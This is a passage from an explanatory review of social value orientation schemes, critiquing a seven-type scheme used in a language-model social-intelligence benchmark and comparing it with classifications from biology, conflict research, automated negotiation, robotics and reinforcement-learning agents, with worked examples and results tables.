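For altruism, Chen and colleagues define −1 as neglecting others' interests. To neglect someone's interests is to give them no weight, whereas a person who wants to harm someone gives their interests a negative weight. The two readings place the types in different parts of the circle, even if 0 always means indifference:

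| Type | If −1 on altruism means neglect | If it means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Individualistic (0°) | Competitive (315°) |
| Induction | no preference at all | Sadistic (270°) |
| Conflict | Masochistic (180°) | Sadomasochistic (225°) |

Neglect can't be the intended meaning, because it would turn competitors into ordinary individualists and give induction the same weights as chitchat. The descriptions of competition and induction explicitly mention harm and loss. The description of conflict is less clear, because it combines disregard for both sides' interests with antagonistic or destructive behaviour. Two people who merely disregarded their own and each other's interests would have no reason to fight.

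At the bottom of the self-interest scale, −1 means sacrificing one's own interests, which goes further than neglecting them but doesn't require wanting to lose. People in a destructive quarrel usually want to hurt the other side and accept the damage to themselves. On the circle, these people can be sadists or even competitors, whereas a true sadomasochist would count the damage to themselves as part of the benefit.

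### Motives, outcomes or situations?

Chen and colleagues define both scores as desires, which are motives, but they also call the pair of scores an "outcome" and use it to classify "social worlds", which are situations. The same event can get different labels depending on whether the scores describe motives, outcomes or situations. Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma shows this. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, and defecting does the reverse.

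| Ann's choice | What she wants | Type by motive | Type by effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | the largest total | cooperation | altruism |
| Defects | the most for herself | negotiation | competition |
| Defects | to finish ahead of Ben | competition | competition |

The selfish defector in the second row is a negotiator, and therefore prosocial, when classified by motive, but a competitor, and therefore proself, when classified by effect. Similarly, a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure who gives up 60 points to keep 200 from the other person leaves both of them worse off than the individualistic choice would, which counts as conflict when classified by effect. Labels based on effects also need a baseline, because the same split can be a gain compared with one alternative and a loss compared with another.

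A story's label can't refer to what the protagonist ends up with. Competition stories average about eight plot lines, of which only 1.4 end successfully. The protagonist therefore doesn't achieve the goal in most plot lines of a story that is still classified as competition.

Chen and colleagues write that the characters' social goals shape the orientation of the social world. That comes closest to treating orientation as a motive, but a story has nearly six characters on average, each with goals hidden from the others. In an induction story, one person wants another to suffer a loss and the intended victim presumably does not, so a single label can't describe both. The label makes most sense as a description of the goal that the writers gave the protagonist. It doesn't describe the language model playing the part, which can choose friendly lines in a conflict story.

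The benchmark's quality checks also don't establish how clear the types are. Trained inspectors reviewed every story, with average agreement of 95%. But they knew each story's intended orientation in advance, because one of their tasks was to check whether the characters and setting matched it. They also checked the plot, the ability labels and the difficulty of the questions. A better test would give people unlabelled stories and ask them to choose among the seven types, with particular attention to whether they confuse negotiation with competition.

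Most of these problems go away, without any change to the scores, if both scores describe the protagonist's goal and 0 means no particular concern. An altruism score of −1 would then mean acting to make others worse off, and a self-interest score of −1 would mean accepting a loss. Each of the seven descriptions would fit its pair of scores reasonably well, but negotiation and its 29 stories would have to move from the prosocial group to the proself group. That would leave 77 prosocial, 56 proself and 20 antisocial stories, instead of 106, 27 and 20.

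### How much comes from interdependence theory?

Chen and colleagues present the scheme as an extension of interdependence theory and say that outcome transformations divide orientations into prosocial, proself and antisocial. They cite a 2000 handbook chapter by John Kihlstrom and Nancy Cantor on social intelligence, meaning either the ability to understand and manage other people or a person's stock of knowledge about the social world. The chapter is relevant to a benchmark of social intelligence, but it is an odd source for outcome transformations. The usual source is Kelley and Thibaut's 1978 book, which Chen and colleagues do not cite.

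The scheme also lacks a given matrix, the set of payoffs that an outcome transformation starts from. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which gives artificial agents an SVO, the environment supplies this matrix. The *SOCIALEVAL* stories don't specify how much the promotion is worth to Ann or how bad losing it is for Ben, so there are no payoffs to transform. The writers start from a type and invent characters to fit it.

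The antisocial group seems to be an addition too. Van Lange and colleagues also based their 1997 paper on an interdependence analysis, and none of their three types is antisocial. The seven types resemble the SVO circle because both combine two scores, and giving each of two concerns a positive, zero or negative value always produces the same eight directions and an empty centre.

### What the scheme adds

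The two scores are easy to use. A writer who has never heard of an SVO angle can get a usable label by asking what the protagonist wants for themselves and for the other person. The scheme also separates helping that requires little of the helper from helping that requires a real sacrifice, which everyday language often doesn't distinguish.

Its more important contribution is to name harmful types that the usual tests omit. The usual labels for the Ring Measure leave them out even though it covers the whole circle. UBC Sauder's reference page for researchers, *Ring Measure of Social Values*, lists only altruistic, cooperative, individualistic and competitive orientations.

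Someone trying to prevent harm needs to know whether the person causing it is doing so for gain. If Ann undermines Ben to win the promotion, creating a second post might be enough to stop her. If she isn't a candidate and simply wants him to fail, a second post gives her no reason to stop and may give her another chance to undermine him.

The group name "antisocial" can mislead because it suggests all serious wrongdoing. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models' trust and cooperation, uses the word more broadly than the seven-type scheme does, to include gaining an advantage over other people, or making them worse off, through means such as deception, coercion and rule evasion. If Ann lied about Ben to get the post, that would be antisocial by this definition but proself in the seven-type scheme. The study also has a "self-advancing" category,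 which seems to fit selfish negotiation better than the prosocial group does.

Chen and colleagues wrote far fewer stories for the antisocial types than for the others, with ten each for induction and conflict. They explain that public sources had too few scripts about harming others to use as models, so these stories were harder and more expensive to write. The average story took about 12 hours and cost $40.

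## How do other fields divide the same ground?

Biologists, conflict researchers and computer scientists also classify social behaviour by how it affects oneself and others. They use many of the same words as the seven-type scheme, but for different things. Biologists label effects on reproduction, conflict researchers label strategies, and some computer scientists label the situation two parties are in. The same act can therefore count as selfishness in one field, spite in another and competition in a third.

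### Biology: effects on reproduction

The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social behaviour by whether it helps or harms the individual performing it (the actor) and whether it helps or harms the individual it affects (the recipient). West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, lay out the four combinations:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
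| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The gains and losses are in direct fitness, which is roughly the number of an individual's own offspring that survive to adulthood. West and colleagues count them over a whole lifetime and in absolute terms, rather than relative to the individual's neighbours. Motives don't matter, so a bacterium can count as altruistic.

The four cells of Hamilton's table have the same scores as cooperation (1, 1), competition (1, −1), altruism (−1, 1) and conflict (−1, −1) in the seven-type scheme. The table has no zeros, so it does not include negotiation, assistance or induction.

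Altruism puzzles biologists because it leaves the altruist with fewer offspring. Hamilton explained it by the genes that relatives share. Natural selection can favour an altruistic act if the recipient's gain, multiplied by the relatedness between recipient and actor, exceeds the actor's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the actor loses. Spite can also evolve, but only if a third party gains from the harm. According to *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (2020), the victims must be less genetically similar to the actor than those who gain, so indiscriminate spite cannot evolve.

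### Disputes over the words

Hamilton named selfishness, altruism and spite but left the top-left cell without a name. Some biologists called it "cooperation", but West and colleagues object that others also use that word for behaviour that costs the actor. For example, biologists use the term "cooperative breeding" when animals help raise offspring that aren't their own, even before they know whether the helpers gain from it. West and colleagues propose "mutual benefit" rather than "mutualism", because ecologists use "mutualism" for cooperation between species.

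Some evolutionary biologists reserve "cooperation" for behaviour that natural selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants would produce it anyway, so producing it isn't cooperation. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) calls all behaviour that helps the recipient "cooperation" and all behaviour that harms the recipient "competition". Foster's "competition" includes spite, whereas the seven-type scheme separates harm done for gain from other harm.

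Another dispute is about the time frame for judging whether an act is altruistic. In 1971 Robert Trivers used "reciprocal altruism" to describe unrelated individuals taking turns helping each other. West and colleagues reply that this isn't altruism, because each helper gains over its lifetime. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) traces the disagreement to different time frames, since the same act can be altruistic in the short run and mutually beneficial in the long run.

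A third dispute is about what to compare the actor's result with. Suppose Ann gives up 1 unit to produce 3, which she and Ben share equally. She gets back 1.5, so she is 0.5 better off than if she had done nothing, while Ben gains 1.5. West and colleagues call this mutual benefit. Some researchers who study selection between groups call it "weakly altruistic", because Ann gains less than Ben. The first label is based on Ann's own payoff, which is what an individualist considers, and the second on the difference between her payoff and Ben's, which is what a competitor considers.

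Requejo-Martínez also objects to using "selfishness" only for behaviour that harms others. On this view, an act that benefits both sides is selfish too, because the actor gains from it. Selfishness and cooperativeness are then separate scales, and an act can be high on both. In the seven-type scheme, cooperation combines strong self-interest with strong altruism, which fits this usage better than Hamilton's.

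### When another's fortunes affect one's own

Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, keep Hamilton's four cells but add a number for the actor's stake in the recipient. The stake measures how much the recipient's gains and losses eventually come back to the actor. An act is worthwhile if this sum is positive:

immediate payoff to the actor + stake × payoff to the recipient

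This is the weighted-sum formula for SVO with the stake in place of the weight *w*. But *w* describes how much Ann cares about Ben's payoff, while the stake describes how Ben's fortunes affect her. Two footballers at the same club have a positive stake in each other, which turns negative when their national teams play each other. A completely selfish player can therefore behave like a prosocial one, and a prosocial player like a selfish one.

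People can also be wrong about their stake. Suppose Ann can give up 1 to make someone in another group lose 3, which is worthwhile if her stake in that person is below −1/3. Her stake is 0.5 in members who are allies and −0.8 in the rest, who are rivals. If she knows nothing about the individual and thinks 20% of the group are allies, her average stake is −0.54, so she attacks. If 60% are actually allies, the average is −0.02 and the attack is a mistake. Stewart and colleagues argue that people can resolve such conflicts by judging individuals instead of relying on stereotypes.

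### Conflict research: strategies

Dean Pruitt, one of the inventors of the decomposed game, and Jeffrey Rubin published the dual-concern model in 1986. It predicts how people will handle a conflict from two concerns, each of which can be low or high:

| | Low concern for the other | High concern for the other |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern for self** | Contending | Problem solving |
| **Low concern for self** | Avoiding | Yielding |

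People who contend try to impose their own solution. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of withholding a contribution in a social dilemma. People who yield lower their own demands, and people who solve problems look for an outcome that suits both sides. *School Bullying Is Not a Conflict* (2022) describes a version in which the four strategies are called dominating, obliging, integrating and avoiding, with a fifth, compromising, for medium concern for both sides.

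Neither concern can be negative, so the model covers only the quarter of the SVO circle between 0° and 90° and can't represent someone who wants the other side to lose. Unlike the SVO angle, it also represents how much a person cares. It predicts that someone who cares strongly about both sides will solve problems, while someone who barely cares about either will avoid the conflict.

Both concerns can change with the situation. A University at Buffalo course guide notes that self-concern tends to rise when people think about potential losses and to fall when they fear confrontation. Representatives of a group also tend to have more self-concern than its individual members.

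This research uses "negotiation" both for the setting in which people contend, yield or solve problems and for one of the strategies they can choose. *Negotiating Deals* (De Dreu, 2014) treats it as a strategy, contrasts it with avoiding, giving in and dominating, and notes that people sometimes call it problem solving. That puts negotiation in the cell with high concern for both sides. The seven-type scheme gives it strong self-interest and an altruism score of 0, which is closer to contending. A buyer who pushes for the lowest price the seller will accept is negotiating in the seven-type sense, but not solving problems in the dual-concern sense.

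Negotiators' concern for their own and the other party's outcomes may not be enough to predict their strategy. Rhoades and Carnevale (1999), in *The Behavioral Context of Strategic Choice in Negotiation*, gave undergraduates conflict scenarios that varied both concerns and the other party's behaviour. The results supported the dual concern model when the other party behaved as the participants' own motives would lead them to behave, which was the only condition earlier studies had tested. Someone who intends to solve problems jointly may reconsider when the other party competes.

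### Automated negotiation: which deals exist

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, classify encounters between software agents that different designers have built. Each agent has a goal, which it either achieves or doesn't, and a maximum cost it will bear to achieve it, called the goal's worth. The type of encounter depends on the deals available:

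| Encounter | Deals |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Both agents prefer some deal to having the world to themselves |
| Compromise | Some deals are worthwhile for both, but each would rather have the world to itself |
| Mixed | One agent welcomes the other's presence and the other doesn't |
| Conflict | No deal achieves both goals at a cost both will accept |

Their examples use robots that move blocks between slots on a table. Picking up a block and putting it down each cost 1. A white block is in slot 1 and a black one is in slot 2.

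- **Cooperative:** One robot wants the white block in slot 2, and the other wants the black block in slot 1. Either would need four operations alone, but they can swap the blocks together with two operations each.
- **Compromise:** Each robot wants its block in the other slot, resting on another block. Alone, it would simply put its block on top of the other one, which takes two operations. To satisfy both, they have to fetch two grey blocks as bases, which takes eight operations in total. One robot does six and the other two.
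- **Conflict:** One robot wants white on top of black, and the other wants black on top of white. No arrangement satisfies both.

Suppose that in the compromise example the goals are worth 3 and 6. Their combined worth of 9 covers the cost of 8, so a deal exists. The robots can draw lots so that the first has a 7/8 chance of the easier job, which gives each an expected gain of 0.5. If the goals were worth only 3 and 4, their combined worth would not cover the cost, so no deal would exist and the encounter would be a conflict even though the goals are compatible.

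Agents in conflict can still work together for a while. In another example, two robots want the same block in different slots, but both also want a separate pair of blocks swapped. Each goal is worth 12 and would cost 10 alone. If the robots toss a coin at once to decide who gets its way, each expects to gain 1. If they first swap the pair together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin, each expects to gain 3 by Zlotkin and Rosenschein's own formula. (They print 4, which leaves out the loser's share of the work.)

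All these agents care only about their own results, so an encounter can be "cooperative" without any cooperative motive. In the promotion example, a second post would end the conflict without changing what Ann or Ben wants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein require a goal to be a fixed set of outcomes, which excludes the goal of stopping the other agent from getting whatever it wants. An agent with that aim fits the scheme only once it knows the other's goal and can make preventing it a goal of its own.

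### Robotics: rewards that depend on intentions

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, classify interactions by what a robot is trying to maximize. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to collect reward. Tejwani and colleagues' extended Social MDP adds a social term:

reward = progress towards own physical goal + social term − cost of the action

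The physical goal might be to push a log to a building site. In an earlier version of the model, the social term was the other robot's estimated reward multiplied by a coefficient, which works like *w* in the SVO formula. The robot helps the other robot if the coefficient is positive and hinders it if the coefficient is negative.

The extended version has five social terms, one for each interaction that Tejwani and colleagues take from microsociology, the study of face-to-face encounters. In cooperation, the robot adds its estimate of the other robot's reward, and in conflict it subtracts that estimate. In competition, it adds the estimate if the other robot intends to help and subtracts it if the other intends to hinder. Coercion follows the same rule as competition but counts the robot's own goal a second time. In exchange, which is defined only when both robots intend it, the robot adds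 the other's reward and a small extra weight on the other's physical goal.

The other robot's intentions matter even more than these rules suggest, because its reward can include a social term too. If Ben's robot wants to help Ann's, its reward is its own goal plus hers. If it wants to hinder her robot, its reward is its own goal minus hers. Suppose Ann's robot estimates all this correctly. Substituting Ben's reward into hers gives these totals, before the cost of acting:

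| Ann's robot intends | If Ben's robot helps | If Ben's robot hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2 × own goal + Ben's goal | Ben's goal |
| Conflict | − Ben's goal | 2 × own goal − Ben's goal |
| Competition | 2 × own goal + Ben's goal | 2 × own goal − Ben's goal |
| Coercion | 3 × own goal + Ben's goal | 3 × own goal − Ben's goal |

A cooperative robot that meets a hostile one stops valuing its own goal, because it adopts the hostile robot's entire reward, including the reward for making the cooperative robot fail. The competitive robot helps those who help it and hinders those who hinder it. This behavior is closer to what psychologists call reciprocity than to what they call a competitive orientation, since a competitive person would also try to get ahead of someone friendly.

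Tejwani and colleagues tested the definitions with 72 short videos of two robots in a small simulated world. The robots had the same physical goal or different ones, and each had one of the five social goals or none. Twelve people watched every video and rated how likely each interaction was. The researchers compared the top-rated interaction with the intended one, and also had the model identify the interactions.

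| Interaction | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| Cooperation | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| Exchange | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| Coercion | 72.4% | 65.1% |
| Competition | 62.3% | 47.1% |
| All | 82.3% | 72.6% |

This is a better test of the labels than the *SOCIALEVAL* inspections, because those inspectors knew the intended type. People had the most trouble with competition, probably because it has the same reward as cooperation when the other robot is helpful and the same reward as conflict when the other robot is hostile. The model did much better than an older method, which got 45.7% right, but its score is less impressive than it looks because the same model had also controlled one of the robots in the videos.

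### Vehicles and software agents

Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026), in *Relational Archetypes*, borrow four kinds of interaction from research on traffic and apply them to AI agents:

- **Cooperation:** actors with conflicting goals reduce interference and make things easier for everyone.
- **Assistance:** an extreme form of cooperation that serves only one actor's goals.
- **Competition:** actors whose goals interfere use the interference to succeed themselves.
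- **Confrontation:** an extreme form of competition in which conflicting goals lead to a dispute.

These labels describe relations between particular actors, so several labels can apply to one activity. A driverless taxi assists its passenger while competing with human taxi drivers. An agent that deletes online comments is in confrontation with the people who wrote them, though it presumably assists the website's owner. Lorente and colleagues leave open which actors to count and how much weight to give their goals.

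Lorente and colleagues then add two more categories from a survey of generative AI. "Passive" agents work in the background, such as one that filters email notifications, and "deterministic" agents follow predefined steps. These two categories describe how much control a user has rather than whose interests the agent serves. A deterministic agent could assist one person and harm another, so an agent can fit more than one of the six categories. They present the scheme as preliminary and have not yet tested it.

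### One costly act under eight schemes

Suppose Ann and Ben own neighbouring cafés. Ann rents all the parking spaces outside Ben's café for a month and leaves them empty, which costs her $1,000 and Ben $3,000. In one version, Ben closes and Ann earns an extra $5,000, as she had planned. In another, she gains nothing and never expected to, because she only wants Ben to lose money.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Ann profits in the end | Ann only wants Ben to lose |
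|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | motive | individualistic is enough | sadistic |
| Seven types | mainly motive | competition | conflict |
| Hamilton's table | lifetime effect on offspring | selfishness | spite |
| Stake model | immediate payoffs | spite | spite |
| Dual-concern model | strategy | contending | no match |
| Encounter types | situation | conflict if only one café can survive | conflict |
| Social MDP | reward function | no social goal needed | conflict |
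| Vehicle and agent scheme | relation between actors | competition | confrontation if a dispute follows |

The row for Hamilton's table holds only if money translates into offspring. Hamilton's table and the stake model use the same four cells but classify the first version differently. In Hamilton's table, the act is selfish because Ann's later profit is included. Stewart and colleagues classify the act by its immediate payoffs and treat the later profit as the reason it was worth doing.

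The dual-concern model has no category that fits the second version. Because Ann has little concern for her own money or for Ben, the model predicts that she will avoid the conflict rather than pay to make it worse.

Definitions of spite affect how common it seems. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) describes costly harm as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. Biologists have few clear examples partly because they must show that the actor doesn't benefit later, while psychologists can study people who pay to hurt someone without following them for a lifetime.

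"Competition" also varies in meaning. In *The Influence of Reward on the Social Valence of Interactions* (Alves, Dias and colleagues, 2020), 66 people played a word game under two hidden scoring rules. Under the Competition rule, a player who took a letter that only the other player needed gained nothing, and the other player lost five points. The seven-type scheme doesn't class harm without a gain as competition. Players reported trying to "complicate" things for each other more under this rule than under the Mutual Help rule. But they answered on a single scale from "complicate" to "help", which can't show whether they were trying to raise their own score or lower the other player's.

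### Coercion, exchange and reactions

A table with one sign for each party can't represent a threat. Suppose Ann tells Ben she will rent the parking spaces unless he stops selling a cake that earns him $500 a month. If he gives in, she gains and he loses, so the signs are the same as if she had stolen the money. But Ben gives in only because refusing would cost him $3,000. To describe coercion, a scheme has to include what would happen if the victim refused. Even the Social MDP's reward for coercion has no term for a threat. It mostly gives more weight to the robot's own goal, so any pressure on the other robot has to come from how the first robot pursues that goal.

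Exchange is hard to represent for a similar reason. In Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Each act on its own has the signs of altruism, but if both cooperate, each ends up 1 better off, which is mutual benefit. Neither label shows that each may cooperate only because the other does. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this problem by classifying encounters by possible deals, which include what both agents do. In the Social MDP, two robots can trade objects without an explicit trading rule, and each should give up if the other won't take part.

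A single altruism score also can't show that Ann treats friendly people better than hostile ones, as many of Ackermann and colleagues' participants did. The Social MDP builds this kind of reaction into its definition of competition. It can also represent a robot that helps another robot because that robot is helping a third. Tejwani and colleagues say earlier economic models of altruism and spite cannot do this. But the Social MDP's labels are harder to apply, because an observer has to work out what Ben intends before deciding what Ann is doing.

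## How are orientations built into artificial agents and inferred from their behaviour?

Researchers can write an orientation directly into an artificial agent, whereas they have to infer a person's. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The reward from the environment corresponds to the payoff. The researcher adds an outcome transformation so that what the agent learns also depends on other agents' rewards.

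### Two ways to change the reward

The simpler method is the weighted sum from the SVO circle. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use this version:

effective reward = cos(θ) × own reward + sin(θ) × average reward of the others

An agent at 45° in a five-player game gives each other player's reward a quarter of the weight it gives its own, because the formula averages the others' rewards.

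An earlier method gives each agent a target angle and penalises it for missing the target. It comes from *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, which McKee and colleagues published in 2020. The agent divides the others' average reward by its own and takes the arctangent, which gives the actual angle. Its utility is then:

utility = own reward − penalty weight × |target angle − actual angle|

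Suppose Ann and Ben play their prisoner's dilemma, Ann's target is 45°, and the penalty weight is 0.05 per degree. If Ann alone defects, she gets 4 and Ben gets 1. The arctangent of 1/4 is 14°, so she misses her target by 31° and loses 1.55, which leaves 2.45. If they both cooperate, they get 3 each, the angle is 45°, and she keeps all 3. The table shows Ann's values under the weighted sum and under three targets.

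| Outcome | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Weighted sum, 45° | Target 0° | Target 45° | Target 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Only Ann cooperates | 1, 4 | 3.54 | −2.80 | −0.55 | 0.30 |
| Only Ann defects | 4, 1 | 3.54 | 3.30 | 2.45 | 0.20 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2.83 | −0.25 | 2.00 | −0.25 |

An orientation of 45° means different things under the two methods. Under the weighted sum, Ann wants the largest total, so she cooperates whatever Ben does. With a 45° target, she copies him, because any equal split meets the target, whether the payoffs are large or small. The target is therefore more like a preference for equality than a preference for joint gain.

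A target of 0° also differs from plain selfishness. The penalty disappears only when the others get nothing, so an agent that receives 3 either way would prefer that Ben get 0 rather than 3, while a true individualist would have no preference.

### Apples and a dirty river

McKee and colleagues tested their agents in two games, drawing five players at a time from populations of 30. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back only if other apples remain in the same patch, so eating the last one destroys the patch. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a nearby river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

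For each game, they trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same target and 80 in which the targets varied around a mean. The table gives some of the results. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same, and 0 means that one agent got everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
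| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents collected most of it, because every agent aimed to have less than the others and they couldn't all succeed. Most did the prosocial work, while a few specialised in eating the apples. Someone watching those few would have called them selfish, although their target was also 90°.

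McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2 respectively. However, the populations also differed in their average target. The best mixed populations had a mean of 75°, and no uniform population had a target of 75°. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds share, the totals differ little relative to the variation between runs. An average target of 75° may therefore explain much of the advantage. The best evidence for diversity itself is that a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but Cleanup showed no such effect.

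The targets shaped behaviour. In the two mixed populations that the researchers examined closely, agents with higher targets left the last apples uneaten more often, cleaned more of the river, and started cleaning while apples were still in view. Even so, agents generally acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

### Mixed populations as training partners

Madhushani and colleagues asked whether agents with different orientations make good training partners for a new agent. In three of their games, two agents collect tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet. One of these is a prisoner's dilemma. In another, Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest reward, but defecting is safe. In the third, Chicken, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and the worst result comes when both defect. In a fourth game, five players eat mushrooms that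 reward the eater, the other players or everyone.

In each two-player game, the researchers trained four agents with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. These agents behaved quite differently from one another, while four ordinary selfish agents all played in much the same way. The researchers then trained a new selfish agent against each group. In Stag Hunt, the agent trained against the varied group learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the profitable response in that game.

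In the prisoner's dilemma, the new agent learned only to defect. Madhushani and colleagues explain that its training partners either always cooperated or always defected, so it never gained anything by cooperating. The payoffs help explain why the partners were so rigid. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator got 0. In a single round with these payoffs, a weighted-sum agent cooperates with a cooperator if its angle is above 33.7° and with a defector if its angle is above 14.0°. None of the four angles falls between these thresholds, so none of the agents had a reason to respond to its partner's move. An agent at 20° would have cooperated with defectors and defected against cooperators. The new agent might have learned more from partners with some concern for equality.

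The table compares how the new agents did with partners they had never met, on a scale where 1 is the best score of any agent tested.

| Game | Trained with varied orientations | Trained with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Each score comes from only three training runs, so the small leads in Stag Hunt and the mushroom game are weak evidence that variety helps. In the mushroom game, training the new agent against selfish partners saved at several stages of their learning worked much better than both other methods, scoring 0.846.

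### Fairness and hidden rewards

Other researchers have built a concern for equality into the reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a formula from economics:

utility = [α × own reward^ρ + (1 − α) × other's reward^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ sets how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. The paper gives this value as 0, which seems to be an error. As ρ falls, the smaller reward counts for more, until it alone matters. With α at 1/2 and ρ at −1, Ann values mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 2, and either unequal outcome at 1.6, so she makes the same choice as Ben.

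Wei and colleagues apply the formula to future rewards instead of past ones. This matters in games such as Cleanup, where an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet but may soon have apples to eat. Their agents earned more in total than selfish agents or agents with inequity aversion alone, and the earnings were spread more equally.

All of these methods let each agent see the others' rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but rarely possible outside one. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need for this access. Each agent learns from its own experience which events bring a reward, then uses this knowledge to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. For example, an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for eating an apple assumes that another agent eating an apple has also earned 1.

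In the five-agent Escape Room game, three agents have to pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each, before the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish agents never learn to pull it. Agents that valued the others' estimated rewards reached the highest possible total of 17, as did agents with access to the true rewards. Agents that used an SVO formula with estimated rewards reached about half that total. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the low weight on others' rewards that they had selected during tuning.

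In Clean Up, a version of the river game, the most productive group had access to true rewards and collected 1,530 apples. Two of its five agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest agent earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. True rewards also produced the highest total in Commons Harvest, a game much like HarvestPatch.

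The method depends on agents valuing the same things. When two of the five valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the others couldn't learn this by watching them. The group still cooperated, but the two got about twice the return because everyone ate about as many apples as before. Agents with access to the true rewards didn't adjust for the difference either. The inequity-averse agents' cooperation also collapsed when each could see only the part of the map around itself.

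The meaning of an angle also depends on the formula. In one of the two versions that Mohamed and colleagues tested, the agent's own result counts once by itself and again inside the SVO term. With that term at full strength and an angle of 45°, the weights are 1.71 on the agent's own result and 0.71 on the others' average, which would correspond to an angle of 22.5° in a plain weighted sum. Researchers therefore can't compare agents from different studies by their angles alone.

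### Estimating a driver's angle

Engineers have built orientations into automated vehicles too. *Learn2Drive* (2025) describes a neural network that sets a car's acceleration by weighing the car's performance against that of the human drivers around it. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses an angle to represent how each human driver at a bottleneck weighs their own delay against the extra delay they cause everyone else.

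An automated car also needs to know how other drivers will behave. If it is waiting to turn left across traffic, it can go sooner if it can tell that an oncoming driver will slow down. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, proposed estimating each driver's SVO angle from the way their car moves. The method has four steps:

1. Learn from recorded human driving what drivers find rewarding, such as making progress, staying comfortable and keeping a distance from other cars.
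2. For each possible angle, predict the path the driver would take to maximise the weighted sum of their own reward and the other car's, assuming that the other driver also chooses their best response.
3. Compare these paths with the driver's actual path. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. Use the most likely angle to predict what the driver will do next, and plan the automated car's own movements accordingly.

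The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on Highway 101 in the United States. The baseline model treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lane.

| Model of the other drivers | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Obstacles | 1.000 |
| Selfish players | 0.947 |
| Players with one fixed angle per merge | 0.821 |
| Players with a continuously updated angle | 0.753 |

The full method reduced the error by 25%, but some of this came from treating drivers as players who respond to one another. A fairer test of SVO is to compare the method with one that treats drivers as selfish players, which gives a reduction of about 20%. Some of that may still come from flexibility, because the model keeps refitting the SVO value to a driver's recent movements. Such a value could improve predictions even if it measured something other than concern for others, such as how much of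 a hurry the driver is in.

In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane looked selfish after two seconds and left no room. By five seconds, the driver had dropped back to open a gap, and the estimated angle had become more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap and looked selfish again. People's scores on SVO tests are much more stable, so an angle that changes twice during one merge is better understood as describing the manoeuvre than the person.

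Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. But a merging driver's lane is about to end, so they may push in because they have more to lose by waiting, without caring any less about the other driver.

In a simulated merge with a known true angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were affecting each other. Before that, the movements of the driver didn't show how the driver weighed the other car's interests, and afterwards the estimate drifted away from the true angle. In another simulation, an automated car waiting to turn left correctly predicted that two selfish drivers would not yield. It then turned in front of a third, altruistic driver, who slowed down.

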